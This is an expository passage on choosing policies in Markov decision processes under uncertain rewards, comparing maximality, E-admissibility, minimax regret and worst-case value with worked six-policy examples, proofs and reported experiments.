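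Levi's main example has two gambles and the option of declining both. In reward terms, the first gamble is worth 55 under r₁ and −45 under r₂, the second is worth −45 and 55, and declining is worth 0. If r₁ has weight w and r₂ has weight 1 − w, where w can be anything from 0 to 1, the first gamble is worth 100w − 45 and the second is worth 55 − 100w. At every weight at least one of them is worth more than 0, so E-admissibility rejects declining. If the payoffs are instead 45 and −55, declining is best for every w from 0.45 to 0.55, and E-admissibility permits all three options. Maximality permits all three in both versions, because no option beats another at every weight. Levi concludes that maximality ignores information about how much better one option is than another.

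This is a fair criticism of maximality, but it doesn't quite establish that declining is a mistake in the first version. An agent that declines knows that one of the gambles is worth more, but not which one, and it could lose 45 by taking a gamble. Similarly, policy 5 guarantees 2.35, while the best guarantee among the E-admissible policies is 2.28, from policy 3. E-admissibility ignores guarantees. It permits policy 1, which is best only for w between 2/3 and 0.7 and beats policy 3 there by at most 0.1, even though policy 1 is worth 1.76 less than policy 2 at w = 0.28.

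### Why randomising makes the two rules agree

There is another reason to reject policy 5. Suppose the agent may toss a weighted coin, and follows policy 2 with probability 0.2 and policy 3 with probability 0.8. The mixture is worth

0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.40 under r₁, and

0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.40 under r₂.

The mixture is therefore worth 2.40 at every weight, 0.05 more than policy 5. Any mixture that gives policy 2 a probability between about 0.12 and 0.23 also beats policy 5 at every weight. Once mixtures are allowed, maximality rejects policy 5 too.

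Maximality and E-admissibility permit exactly the same policies when the agent can follow any randomised policy and the reward set is convex, closed and bounded. A policy that is best for some reward is never dominated, so it remains to prove that every policy that is best for no reward is dominated by another policy.

Let μ be the occupancy measure of such a policy π, and let M be the set of all available occupancy measures.

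1. For each r in R, let g(r) be the shortfall of π, the largest value of (μ′ − μ)·r over all μ′ in M. Since π is not best for any r in the set, g(r) is always positive.

2. M has finitely many corners, so g is the largest of finitely many linear functions and is continuous. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its minimum. Call the minimum δ. It is one of the values of g, so it is positive too.

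3. The expression (μ′ − μ)·r is linear in μ′ and linear in r, and both M and R are convex, closed and bounded. The minimax theorem says that in this case the order of the two choices makes no difference:

min over r of max over μ′ of (μ′ − μ)·r = max over μ′ of min over r of (μ′ − μ)·r.

4. The left side is δ, so the right side is δ too. Some occupancy measure μ* therefore has a lead of at least δ over μ under every reward in R. The policy with occupancy measure μ* dominates π.

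The third step is the key one. Its left side allows a different rival policy for each reward, while its right side requires one rival for all of them. By the theorem, a single randomised rival can guarantee as large a lead as a rival that knew the reward would have under the least favourable reward. For policy 5 the smallest shortfall is 0.05, at w = 0.4, and the mixture guarantees a lead of the same size. Grand-Clément uses the same theorem to show that the highest value any policy can guarantee equals the lowest optimal value over the rewards in the set. Both are 2.40 in the example.

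Walley proved the equivalence for sets of probabilities in his 1991 book. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues proved it again in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* and showed that the dominating option can always be chosen to be best for some member of the set. The mixture of policies 2 and 3 has this property. At w = 0.4, both policies are worth 2.40 and no policy is worth more, so every mixture of the two is optimal there. A mixture of policies 1 and 2 is never optimal, because no weight makes both best.

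The proof requires that a policy's occupancy measure not depend on the reward. It fails for a policy that asks the user questions and acts on the answers, because the answers, and therefore the policy's occupancy measure, depend on the reward.

### Testing a policy

The theorem also gives two ways to test a policy in a large decision process. One is the linear program for maximality, which looks for μ* and has δ as its maximum. The other looks for a reward that makes the policy optimal. Its unknowns are a reward function r in R and a number v(s) for each state, subject to

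v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)·v(s′) for every state and action,

Σ ρ(s)·v(s) ≤ Σ μ(s, a)·r(s, a).

The first line forces v(s) to be at least the best value obtainable from s. The second then forces the policy's own value to be at least the best value obtainable from the start. If some r in R and some v satisfy both lines, the policy is optimal for that r. Otherwise, it is not optimal for any reward in the set. When linear inequalities define R, checking this takes one linear program, with 500 unknowns for the 10-by-10 grid.

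E-admissibility is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to find the feasible set, meaning the rewards for which a demonstrator's policy is optimal. A policy is E-admissible if the feasible set for a demonstrator who followed it would overlap R.

E-admissibility requires the whole policy to be optimal for a single reward, so an agent working backwards from the last decision can't treat each state separately. Suppose a chance event leads to one of two states, and the agent faces the six policies in each. In either state taken alone, E-admissibility permits both policy 1 and policy 2. But following policy 1 in one state and policy 2 in the other is not optimal for any reward, because policy 1 is optimal only for weights of at least 2/3 and policy 2 only for weights of at most 0.4. The agent therefore has to record which rewards make each continuation optimal, and combine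 only continuations that have such a reward in common.

### Pareto-optimal policies and weighted sums

People who design systems with several objectives, such as speed and fuel use, know this equivalence in another form. Grand-Clément describes decision processes with several reward functions and no agreed weighting between them. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no policy Pareto-dominates it, and weakly Pareto optimal if no policy is better on every objective. If the objectives are the corners of a reward set, maximality permits exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal policies, and its looser version permits exactly the Pareto-optimal ones.

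The usual way to find Pareto-optimal policies is to give each objective a weight, add up the weighted rewards, and solve the process with that sum as its only reward function. If the weights sum to 1, the total is a weighted average of the corners, so it lies in the convex reward set, and policies found this way are E-admissible. The practical question is whether the method can miss any Pareto-optimal policies.

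When all the objectives share one transition rule, Grand-Clément proves that the achievable lists of values form a polytope whose corners come from deterministic policies. He also proves that, for a polytope, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the objectives with all weights positive. For weakly Pareto-optimal policies, some weights may be zero. Searching over weighted sums therefore misses none of these policies, as long as randomised policies are available. If the objectives have different transition rules, even finding the best policy for an equal weighting of two of them is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

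Without randomisation, none of the other five policies Pareto-dominates policy 5, but no weighting selects it. At the two ends of the range, w = 0.28 and w = 0.7, policy 2 is worth 2.88 and 1.20, policy 3 is worth 2.28 and 2.70, and policy 5 is worth 2.35 at both. On a graph of these pairs, the straight line from policy 2 to policy 3 passes through (2.40, 2.40), and policy 5 lies just below it. A designer who draws up a shortlist by trying every weighting will miss policy 5, which they might have liked for being equally good on both objectives.

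### When the rules still disagree

The theorem has three conditions, and the rules can disagree if any of them fails.

**Randomised policies may be unavailable.** Grand-Clément gives the example of choosing medical treatments, where it would be hard to explain to practitioners that a random number generator had made part of the decision. Levi thinks menus containing every mixture are the exception. He points out that if all menus included every mixture, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. Walley, however, considers it reasonable to assume that mixtures are available.

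Walley's assumption seems better for an agent in a decision process, because the agent needs only a source of random numbers to follow a randomised policy. Even without one, an agent that faces the same choice many times can follow policy 2 in one round out of five and policy 3 in the other four. If the discount factor is close to 1, this is worth nearly as much as the mixture. The disagreement therefore matters most for single, large decisions where the agent is not allowed to randomise.

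**E-admissibility can reject a good compromise when the reward set isn't convex.** Suppose the set contains two rival moral views but no weighted averages of them. Option A is worth 10 on the first view and −100 on the second. Option B is worth −100 on the first and 10 on the second. Option C is worth 9 on both. C isn't best on either view, so E-admissibility rejects it and permits only A and B, each of which is very bad on one view. Randomising doesn't help, since a fair coin toss between A and B has an expected value of −45 on both views. Maximality permits C. If the set also contains every weighted average of the two views, E-admissibility permits C too, because C is best whenever the weight on the first view is between about 0.01 and 0.99.

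Adding averages to the set never changes what maximality permits, so only E-admissibility requires deciding whether to include them. If one of the two views is correct and the agent doesn't know which, there is a good case for including them. An agent with a prior would plan for the mean reward, which is an average of the two, and C is best under nearly every prior. It would be odd for an agent to reject C just because it had no settled prior. If the set represents a real conflict of values, an average sets a rate of exchange between those values, and people on both sides may deny that any such rate exists. But using E-admissibility without the averages gives such a bad result in this example that they would need a strong reason to do it.

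Levi assumes the sets are convex. Seidenfeld and colleagues do not, for a reason that comes from probability. An expert may be sure that two events are independent but unsure how likely they are. Suppose one distribution gives each event a probability of 0.2 and another gives each 0.8. Their equal average gives each event a probability of 0.5 but gives both occurring together 0.34, whereas independence would require 0.25. Under the averaged distribution, learning whether one event occurred changes the probability of the other, which is not true of any distribution in the original set. A reward set has a similar structure if, for example, the evidence shows that the user cares about exactly one of several things.

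Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that for any two different sets of probabilities, convex or not, E-admissibility permits different options on some finite menu. For example, three policies might be worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) under two base rewards. At any weight other than 1/2, one of the first two policies is worth more than 0.5, so E-admissibility permits the third only if the set contains the weight 1/2. Maximality permits it whenever the set contains weights on both sides of 1/2, even if it doesn't contain 1/2 itself.

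**The reward set may not be closed,** meaning part of its boundary is missing. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three base rewards, whose weights p₁, p₂ and p₃ sum to 1. Option X is worth 0.2 under all three. Option Y is worth 1 under the first and 0 under the others. Option Z is worth −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 respectively. The set contains all weights with p₁ ≤ 1/3 and p₂ ≤ 2p₁, except those on the edge p₂ = 2p₁ with p₁ ≤ 0.2.

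Z is worth 0.2 − (2p₁ − p₂), so it is never worth more than X and equals X only on the edge. On the part of the edge that remains, p₁ is above 0.2, so Y, which is worth p₁, beats both. Z is therefore never best, but no mixture of X and Y beats it everywhere. X alone fails to because it only ties with Z on the remaining edge. A mixture with any share of Y is worth less than 0.2 when p₁ is small, so it loses to Z at small p₁ close to the missing edge, where Z is worth almost 0.2. Z is therefore maximal, even with all mixtures available, but not E-admissible.

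If we put back a single point of the missing edge, with weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, E-admissibility permits all three options, because each is worth 0.2 there. Maximality permits the same options as before, and Schervish and colleagues show that this holds for every menu. Comparing options two at a time therefore can't reveal whether that point is in the set.

This matters little in practice. Limits such as "this reward is at most b" produce closed sets. A strict preference, such as "x is better than y", leaves out part of the boundary, but an agent can restore it by reading the statement as "x is at least as good as y".

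### Can a coin toss be better than both of its results?

The case against policy 5 relies on a mixture that chooses between policies 2 and 3 by a coin toss. After the toss, the agent follows one of those two policies, and neither beats policy 5 under every weight. It may seem strange to prefer the toss to policy 5 without preferring either policy it could select.

The philosopher Harvey Lederman (2023) turns this thought into a principle in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. He proposes that if someone prefers lottery f to lottery g, they must prefer some possible outcome of f to some possible outcome of g, and he calls this Negative Dominance. The principle is uncontroversial for people who can rank all outcomes, but it becomes a real restriction when some outcomes are unranked. Preferring the mixture to policy 5 violates it.

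Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, illustrates the principle with Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks and always wants more of each. She has no preference between keeping her collection and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping it and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. Should she prefer a fair coin toss between the two trades to keeping what she has? On average the toss gains her one marble and one matchstick, which she would gladly accept, but she doesn't prefer either trade to her present collection.

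Under Negative Dominance, Mira shouldn't prefer the toss. Lederman shows that this principle conflicts with two assumptions that look harmless. The first is that Mira values a gamble at its average when only one of the goods is at stake. The second is the Independence axiom of expected utility theory, which holds that she weakly prefers A to B if and only if she weakly prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is the same. In the argument below, (matchsticks, marbles) denotes gains and losses of each good.

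1. Mira is indifferent between keeping what she has and a fair gamble between (4, 0) and (−4, 0). The same goes for a fair gamble between (0, 4) and (0, −4).

2. By Independence, she is also indifferent between keeping what she has and a gamble with all four of these results, each with probability 1/4.

3. Improve two of the results by changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). She prefers the improved gamble to what she has.

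4. Regroup the results. A fair gamble between (−4, 4) and (0, 4) involves only matchsticks, so it is as good as (−2, 4). A fair gamble between (4, 0) and (4, −4) involves only marbles, so it is as good as (4, −2).

5. By Independence, the improved gamble is as good as the toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2). Mira should therefore prefer the toss to what she has, which Negative Dominance forbids.

An agent with a set of linear reward functions can't avoid this conclusion. If a matchstick is worth a and a marble is worth b, the toss is worth a + b more than nothing for any positive a and b. Banning randomized policies wouldn't help, because the transitions of a decision process are often random too. A deterministic policy may lead to the results of policy 2 with probability 1/5 and those of policy 3 with probability 4/5, and it then beats policy 5 just as the mixture does.

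One reply is to give up Negative Dominance. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, think this is the most natural move for people who accept unranked outcomes, especially those who see a gap in a ranking as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. This view fits a set of candidate rewards well when one of them is correct. Under whichever reward is correct, at least one of policies 2 and 3 is better than policy 5, and so is the mixture. The agent therefore has good reason to prefer the mixture without knowing which of the two policies is better, so Negative Dominance has little force on this reading of the set.

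Negative Dominance has more force if the set represents a person whose values conflict, so that no reward is the correct one. Lederman notes that someone who thinks betterness itself has gaps can't appeal to a hidden fact about which result is better. Tarsney and colleagues give a different argument against the principle, using cases that involve several people. Let a and b be two lives that are unranked, and let a⁺ be a slightly better version of a. In the first lottery, one person gets a, the other gets b, and a coin decides who gets which. In the second, both people get a⁺ on heads and b on tails. Each person has a better prospect in the second lottery, yet none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first. Anyone who thinks that a better prospect for everybody makes a lottery better must either reject Negative Dominance or deny that lives like a and b can be unranked. Tarsney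 and colleagues use the case mainly to argue for the denial.

Their argument applies to policy 5 if the two ends of the reward range stand for the interests of two people. The mixture gives each person an expected value of 2.40, but after the toss they get either 2.88 and 1.20 or 2.28 and 2.70. Policy 5 gives each of them 2.35 for certain. Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge that some egalitarians will reject the principle about prospects because they care about equality in the final outcome. These egalitarians have a reason to keep policy 5. Lederman doubts that the principle applies when the conflict is between abstract values inside one person, because marbles and matchsticks don't have interests that an agent could treat unfairly.

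Another reply is to keep Negative Dominance and give up Independence. Lederman proves that this is consistent. In his theory, a gamble is worth its average only if all its possible results are ranked against each other, and a gamble that offers better chances of better results is still preferable. But he has no explanation for why Independence should fail in the cases where his theory violates it. The familiar reason for rejecting the axiom, that people may dislike risk, doesn't apply to Mira, who is risk-neutral. An agent with a reward set would also lose a great deal by giving up Independence, since it could no longer calculate a policy's value as the reward times the occupancy.

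The last option is to conclude that rational preferences have no gaps. Lederman takes the puzzle as only slight evidence for this, because "better than" may be less orderly for gambles than for outcomes.

### Consistency from one menu to another

Negative Dominance counts against both rules when the options are policy 5 and the mixture, since both rules require the mixture. But one of Lederman's arguments for the principle is a problem only for maximality. He finds it bizarre that Mira might be free to keep what she has or make either trade, yet be required to choose a toss between the trades when the toss replaces them as an option. Maximality has this result, but E-admissibility doesn't, because it already rules out keeping what she has when both trades are available. The trades are worth 4a − 2b and 4b − 2a, which add up to 2a + 2b, so at least one of them is always worth more than nothing.

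Lederman considers this answer, which he draws from Levi's work, and objects that if Mira may keep what she has when she is offered either trade alone, it is unclear why she may not when she is offered both. The same question arises for policy 5, which E-admissibility permits when the only alternative is policy 2 or the only alternative is policy 3, but not when both are available.

Economists have names for the consistency conditions involved, most of them due to Amartya Sen. Levi reports which of them each rule satisfies.

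| Condition | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha: an option permitted from a large menu is permitted from any smaller menu that contains it | satisfies | satisfies |
| Gamma: an option permitted from each of several menus is permitted from all of them combined | satisfies | violates |
| Beta: if two options are both permitted from a small menu, a larger menu permits both or neither | violates | violates |

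Policy 5 is the counterexample to gamma. The counterexample to beta starts with a menu of policies 5 and 6, where both rules permit both policies. When policy 1 is added to the menu, both rules reject policy 6 but still permit policy 5.

Levi doesn't regard the failure of gamma as a fault. Policy 5 can be defended against policy 2 because w may be above 0.4125, and against policy 3 because w may be below 0.35. Each argument is sound by itself, but w can't be in both ranges at once. If there is one correct weight, this seems to answer Lederman's question completely. Someone with conflicting values could say that both considerations are real and that neither has to override the other. Maximality suits that person better, though they would have to explain why policy 5 stops being acceptable when a coin becomes available.

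Seidenfeld and colleagues make this last point into an axiom. It says that if an option is unacceptable on a menu that includes all mixtures, it is also unacceptable before the mixtures are added. Maximality violates the axiom and E-admissibility satisfies it. Their other axioms are:

- Adding options to a menu never makes a rejected option acceptable.
- Deleting rejected options never makes another rejected option acceptable.
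- Mixing every option with the same further option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which are rejected. (This is a version of Independence, and maximising worst-case value violates it.)
- Rejections carry over to the limit when a sequence of menus converges.
- Replacing an option with one that is at least as good in every state never rescues a different option that was rejected.

A rule satisfies all of these if it permits exactly the options that are best for some member of a fixed set. Conversely, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that any rule satisfying them comes from a set of probability-utility pairs, although the utilities may depend slightly on the state. They say their 1995 axioms for preferences between two options can serve as a foundation for maximality.

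### How close a policy comes to being best

Both rules give a yes or no answer, which doesn't show how narrowly a policy passes or fails. The smallest shortfall δ from the proof is a natural measure of how far a policy is from being E-admissible.

| Policy | Smallest shortfall | Where it occurs | Maximality (six policies only) | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | where each is best | permits | permits |
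| 4 | 0.40 | w = 0.4 | rejects | rejects |
| 5 | 0.05 | w = 0.4 | permits | rejects |
| 6 | 0.02 | w = 0.7 | rejects | rejects |

Policy 6 comes closer to being best than policy 5, but maximality rules out policy 6 and allows policy 5. This is only because a single policy on the list beats policy 6 everywhere, while it takes a mixture of two to beat policy 5 everywhere. An agent that doesn't mind small losses could permit every policy whose smallest shortfall is below some tolerance. A tolerance of 0.03 would allow policy 6, and 0.06 would also allow policy 5.

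E-admissible policies can be compared by how much of the reward set each is best for. Policy 3 is best over about 63 per cent of the range of w, policy 2 over 29 per cent and policy 1 over 8 per cent. Choosing between them by these percentages treats equal lengths of the range as equally important, and an agent that accepted this could have started with a uniform prior over w.

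## Minimax regret and how it differs from maximising worst-case value

E-admissibility still leaves the agent with policies 1, 2 and 3. Two older rules usually narrow the choice to one policy without a prior, because they depend on how much the agent could lose. Minimax regret selects the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available policy. The worst-case value rule selects the policy with the highest minimum value.

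### From regret to a choice

The regret of a policy π under a reward r is the value the agent gives up by following π:

Regret(π, r) = V*(r) − V(π, r),

where V*(r) is the highest value of any available policy under r. The maximum regret of π is its largest regret over all the rewards in R. Minimax regret chooses the policy whose maximum regret is smallest. The worst-case value rule skips the comparison with V*(r): it takes each policy's lowest value over R and chooses the policy for which this is highest.

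Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, credit minimax regret to Jürg Niehans and Leonard Savage. Regan and Boutilier note that Savage suggested the rule without endorsing it. He was responding to the statistician Abraham Wald, who thought the worst-case approach reasonable for someone without a prior. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, quotes Savage calling Wald's criterion "ultrapessimistic" in 1951.

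In the six-policy example, the agent can find a policy's maximum regret by checking only the two ends of the range of w. V* is the largest of several straight lines in w, so it is convex (it curves upwards or stays straight). Subtracting the policy's own straight line from V* gives its regret, which is also convex and so has its maximum at an end.

| Policy | Regret at w = 0.28 | Regret at w = 0.7 | Maximum regret | Worst-case value |
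|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 1.948 | 0.02 | 1.948 | 0.93 |

If the agent can't randomise, both rules choose policy 5, which isn't E-admissible. But neither rule chooses a policy that maximality rejects. If π′ beats π under every reward in a closed and bounded set, it does so by at least some fixed amount, so π′ has a lower maximum regret and a higher worst-case value.

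### Where the two rules disagree

Manski points out that the two rules coincide when the best attainable value is the same in every case. Regret is then a constant minus value, so the largest regret occurs where value is lowest. The best values at the two ends, 2.88 and 2.80, are almost equal, which explains why both rules select policy 5.

In an example from Halpern and Leung, a delivery robot has dropped a box of 1,000 cupcakes and broken either one or ten. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten, so the best achievable value differs greatly between the two cases.

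| Action | One broken | Ten broken | Maximum regret | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Open the box and check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | −4,999 |

The robot goes back under the worst-case value rule but checks under minimax regret. Going back is safe, but it forfeits 10,000 if only one cupcake is broken. The case for checking is weaker than the table suggests if the robot can choose at random. Tossing a fair coin to decide between continuing and going back has a maximum regret of 5,000, only 1 more than checking.

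Minimax regret can also lead to choosing the option we know least about. Manski describes data on young male offenders in Utah, of whom judges confined 11 per cent. Within two years, 23 per cent of those confined and 41 per cent of the others had committed no new offence. Nobody knows how either group would have fared under the other sentence. If judges confined everyone, the share who committed no new offence could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 91.5 per cent. If they confined nobody, it would be between 36.5 and 47.5 per cent. Maximising worst-case value means confining nobody, because 36.5 is more than 2.5. Minimising maximum regret means confining everyone, because that could turn out at most 47.5 − 2.5 = 45 points worse than confining nobody, while confining nobody could turn out 91.5 − 36.5 = 55 points worse than confining everyone.

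Few people would base a sentencing policy on that calculation, because its result depends on the possibility that confinement would have worked for every one of the 89 per cent who were not confined. Someone who doesn't find that possibility credible should narrow the set to exclude it. Both rules depend entirely on extreme cases, though often on different ones.

Savage's complaint about pessimism concerns the kind of extreme case that arises if we add to the six-policy example a reward function under which every policy is worth 0.5. All six policies then have the same worst-case value, so maximising worst-case value can't distinguish between them, even though the agent's choice makes no difference under the added reward function. Minimax regret is unaffected because every policy has zero regret under that reward function. Manski reports a similar result for choosing treatments from trial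 data, where maximising worst-case value ignores the data, whatever they are.

### Why the best mixture is optimal for an average reward

Randomising lowers the smallest achievable maximum regret. Suppose the agent follows policy 2 with probability q and policy 3 otherwise. Its regret is 0.6(1 − q) at w = 0.28 and 0.1 + 1.5q at w = 0.7. Raising q reduces the first and increases the second, so the maximum is smallest where they are equal, at q = 5/21. Both regrets are then 16/35, or about 0.457, compared with 0.53 for policy 5.

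We can show that no other mixture does better by considering an adversary who draws the reward from some distribution over the corners of R.

1. Allowing the adversary to randomise doesn't change a policy's maximum regret, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

2. Expected regret is linear in the policy's occupancy measure and linear in the adversary's probabilities. By the minimax theorem there is a saddle point, a policy and a distribution such that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

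3. At the saddle point, the agent's policy minimises expected regret against the adversary's distribution. As with a prior, this means that the policy is optimal for the mean reward, r̄.

In the example, the adversary picks w = 0.28 with probability 5/7 and w = 0.7 with probability 2/7, which gives a mean weight of 0.4. The average best value is 5/7 × 2.88 + 2/7 × 2.80 = 20/7. No policy is worth more than 2.40 at w = 0.4, so every policy has an expected regret of at least 20/7 − 2.40 = 16/35 against this adversary. No policy can therefore have a maximum regret below 16/35, and the mixture achieves this bound.

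If randomised policies are available and the reward set includes its averages, every minimax-regret policy is therefore E-admissible. In the earlier example of two moral views, the compromise C has a maximum regret of 1, while each extreme option has a maximum regret of 110. Unlike E-admissibility, minimax regret selects C whether or not the set includes averages, because a policy's maximum regret always occurs at a corner of the set.

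The probabilities 5/7 and 2/7 are not beliefs about the reward. Computing r̄ is not enough to choose a policy, because policies 2 and 3 tie at w = 0.4. An agent that planned only for this weight might follow policy 2, which has a maximum regret of 1.60. The worst-case value rule picks the mixture from the previous section, which follows policy 2 with probability 1/5 and has a maximum regret of 0.48. That mixture guarantees a value of 2.40, compared with about 2.34 for the minimax-regret mixture.

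### Computing a minimax-regret policy

If the agent knows the transition probabilities and has a finite list of rewards r₁, …, r_m, it can first solve m ordinary planning problems to find each V*(r_i). A single linear program then gives the answer. Its unknowns are an occupancy measure μ and a number δ. The program minimises δ subject to the usual flow equations for μ and

V*(r_i) − Σ μ(s, a)·r_i(s, a) ≤ δ for every i.

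Replacing each V*(r_i) with 0 turns this into a program for the worst-case value rule, with −δ as the guaranteed value.

A reward set defined by inequalities is harder to handle because it may have too many corners to list. For worst-case value, duality again replaces the list with a few extra unknowns. This doesn't work for regret, where the adversary chooses both a reward r and the rival policy that the agent should have followed. The rival policy's value is r times that policy's occupancy measure, a product of two unknowns, so finding the maximum regret of even a fixed policy is no longer a linear problem.

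Regan and Boutilier find the minimax-regret policy by constraint generation. Their algorithm keeps a short list of rewards and alternates between two calculations. The first finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the list, which gives a lower bound on the minimax regret over the whole set. The second searches the whole set for the reward under which that policy has the most regret, and adds it to the list. When the regret found by the search equals the bound, the policy is optimal. If the list for the six policies starts with w = 0.28 alone, the first calculation returns policy 2, which has no regret at that weight. The search then finds that policy 2 has a regret of 1.60 at w = 0.7. With both weights on the list, the first calculation returns the mixture with regret 16/35, and the search finds no reward under which its regret is higher.

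The slowest step is the search, an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair. Exact solutions were feasible only for small processes. Letting the variables take fractional values made the search much faster, and the resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10 per cent in Regan and Boutilier's tests. But the approximation may miss the worst reward function, so the regret it finds is only a lower bound on the policy's true maximum regret.

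*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) uses the connection with E-admissibility instead. The rival policy that causes the most regret is always optimal for some reward in the set, so only such policies need to be considered. Each is optimal on one region of the reward set. The algorithm moves between neighbouring regions until it has found all of these policies, then solves a linear program for the best mixture. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of these policies, which may be very large.

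Minimax regret over several candidate rewards doesn't split into time steps, although regret for a single known reward does. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) write the regret for a known reward as an expected sum of gaps, one per step, where an action's gap is the value lost by taking it once and behaving optimally afterwards. With several candidate rewards, adding up the largest possible gap at each step gives the adversary too much power, as Regan and Boutilier observe, because the reward can then change from one step to the next.

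Suppose an agent chooses between A and B twice. Under r₁ each A earns 1 and each B earns nothing, and under r₂ the rewards are swapped. Choosing A and then B has a regret of 1 under either reward function, while choosing A twice has a regret of 2 under r₂. Summing the worst-case regret of each step gives 2 for every plan, so the sum doesn't reflect the benefit of hedging by choosing one of each.

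Rigter and colleagues limit the error by letting the adversary change the process only every n steps, which takes more computation. When the agent can randomise, the step-by-step method can be wrong even if the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the others, as in a box of rewards, although they present it as exact under that condition. Suppose the agent chooses once between two actions, each with an unknown reward between 0 and 1. Tossing a fair coin has a maximum regret of 1/2, because the agent gets the better action half the time. In the step-by-step method, the adversary sets the rewards after seeing which action the coin selected, so the maximum regret is 1.

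**Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem harder still.** Oh and Kim credit Xu and Mannor with proving that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard even when only the rewards are uncertain. If the agent can't randomise, the problem is NP-hard with only two reward functions. Suppose the agent passes through n states and chooses A or B in each. In state i, A earns aᵢ under r₁ and nothing under r₂, while B earns nothing under r₁ and aᵢ under r₂, after adjusting for discounting. The regret under r₁ is the total of the aᵢ where the agent chose B, and the regret under r₂ is the total where it chose A. Minimising the larger regret means dividing the numbers into two groups with totals as equal as possible, which is the NP-hard partition problem. An agent that can randomise minimises its maximum expected regret by choosing A or B with equal probability in every state.

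In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove a related result, that it is NP-hard to decide whether a single deterministic policy can have no regret in any of a set of decision processes. They start from a logical formula made of clauses and build one process per clause, with one state per variable. The two actions in a state make its variable true or false, and the agent earns 1 if its choices satisfy the clause. A policy with no regret in any process therefore satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is a standard NP-hard problem. These processes differ only in their transitions, so the result, unlike the partition argument, doesn't cover uncertainty about the reward alone.

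### How the rules perform in experiments

Regan and Boutilier compared the two rules on 20 randomly generated processes. Each had ten states, five actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random upper and lower limits on its 50 rewards. A simulated user with a randomly drawn true reward function answered questions that tightened the limits. After each answer, the program computed a new policy using one of the two rules.

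Under the true reward, the minimax-regret policies lost much less than the policies that maximise worst-case value. With the better of two methods for choosing questions, minimax regret reached a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. Except at the very start, its policies also had higher worst-case values than those produced by the rule designed to maximise them.

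The choice rule alone can't explain that last result, since given the same information, the worst-case value rule has the highest guaranteed value by definition. Regan and Boutilier attribute the result to the questions, which depended on the current policy and were more informative under minimax regret. The test also suited minimax regret because it measured loss compared with the best policy, which minimax regret is meant to limit. Still, a user affected by the policy would presumably care about that loss.

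Regan and Boutilier repeated the comparison on a model of two servers sharing three units of computing resource, with 90 states and ten actions. Minimax regret again did better on every measure, and its regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, although there were 900 state-action pairs. Minimax regret took more computing time than the worst-case value rule, but less than three seconds per policy with the faster approximation.

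Lutz and colleagues tested deterministic policies on 13 problems, each a set of 5 to 20 possible decision processes. They gave their exact algorithm and five existing methods five minutes each. Their algorithm found the lowest regret on 11 problems and came within 0.01 of the lowest on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine problems, compared with three for the only other exact method. On a taxi problem with 501 states, its policy had a maximum regret of 12.5. Planning for the average of the six possible processes gave 35.4, and the best of the other methods gave 21.3.

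The three maintenance problems were the only ones in which just the rewards varied, in the form of repair and replacement costs. A very simple method found an optimal policy for these within about a second. It computed the best policy for each candidate process and kept the one with the lowest maximum regret over the whole set. On the six policies, the same method would compare only policies 1 and 2, which are the best at the two ends, and could do no better than a maximum regret of 1.60.

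An agent can also prepare several policies and choose between them once it learns which process it is in. On every benchmark, the largest reduction in regret came from adding a second policy. In two cases, one about managing power use and one about crossing a frozen lake, two policies removed the regret completely. The second policy also gives the largest reduction in the six-policy example, where one deterministic policy leaves a maximum regret of 0.53, preparing policies 2 and 3 leaves 0.10, and adding policy 1 removes the rest. Preparing several policies helps only if the uncertainty is resolved before the agent acts, for example because the user can say which of two plans they prefer.

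### The choice depends on the menu

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option the agent doesn't choose can change which option it does choose. Suppose option A is worth 6 under one reward and 2 under the other, while option B is worth 3 and 4. A's regrets are 0 and 2, and B's are 3 and 0, so the agent chooses A. Now add option C, worth 0 and 8. The best value under the second reward rises from 4 to 8, so the maximum regret is 6 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C. The agent now chooses B, although the values of A and B haven't changed.

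This reversal occurs only when the agent must choose deterministically. If it can randomise, it picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5 when only these are available, and picks A or C with equal probability when C is added. Adding C still changes the choice, but C is now one of the options the agent may pick.

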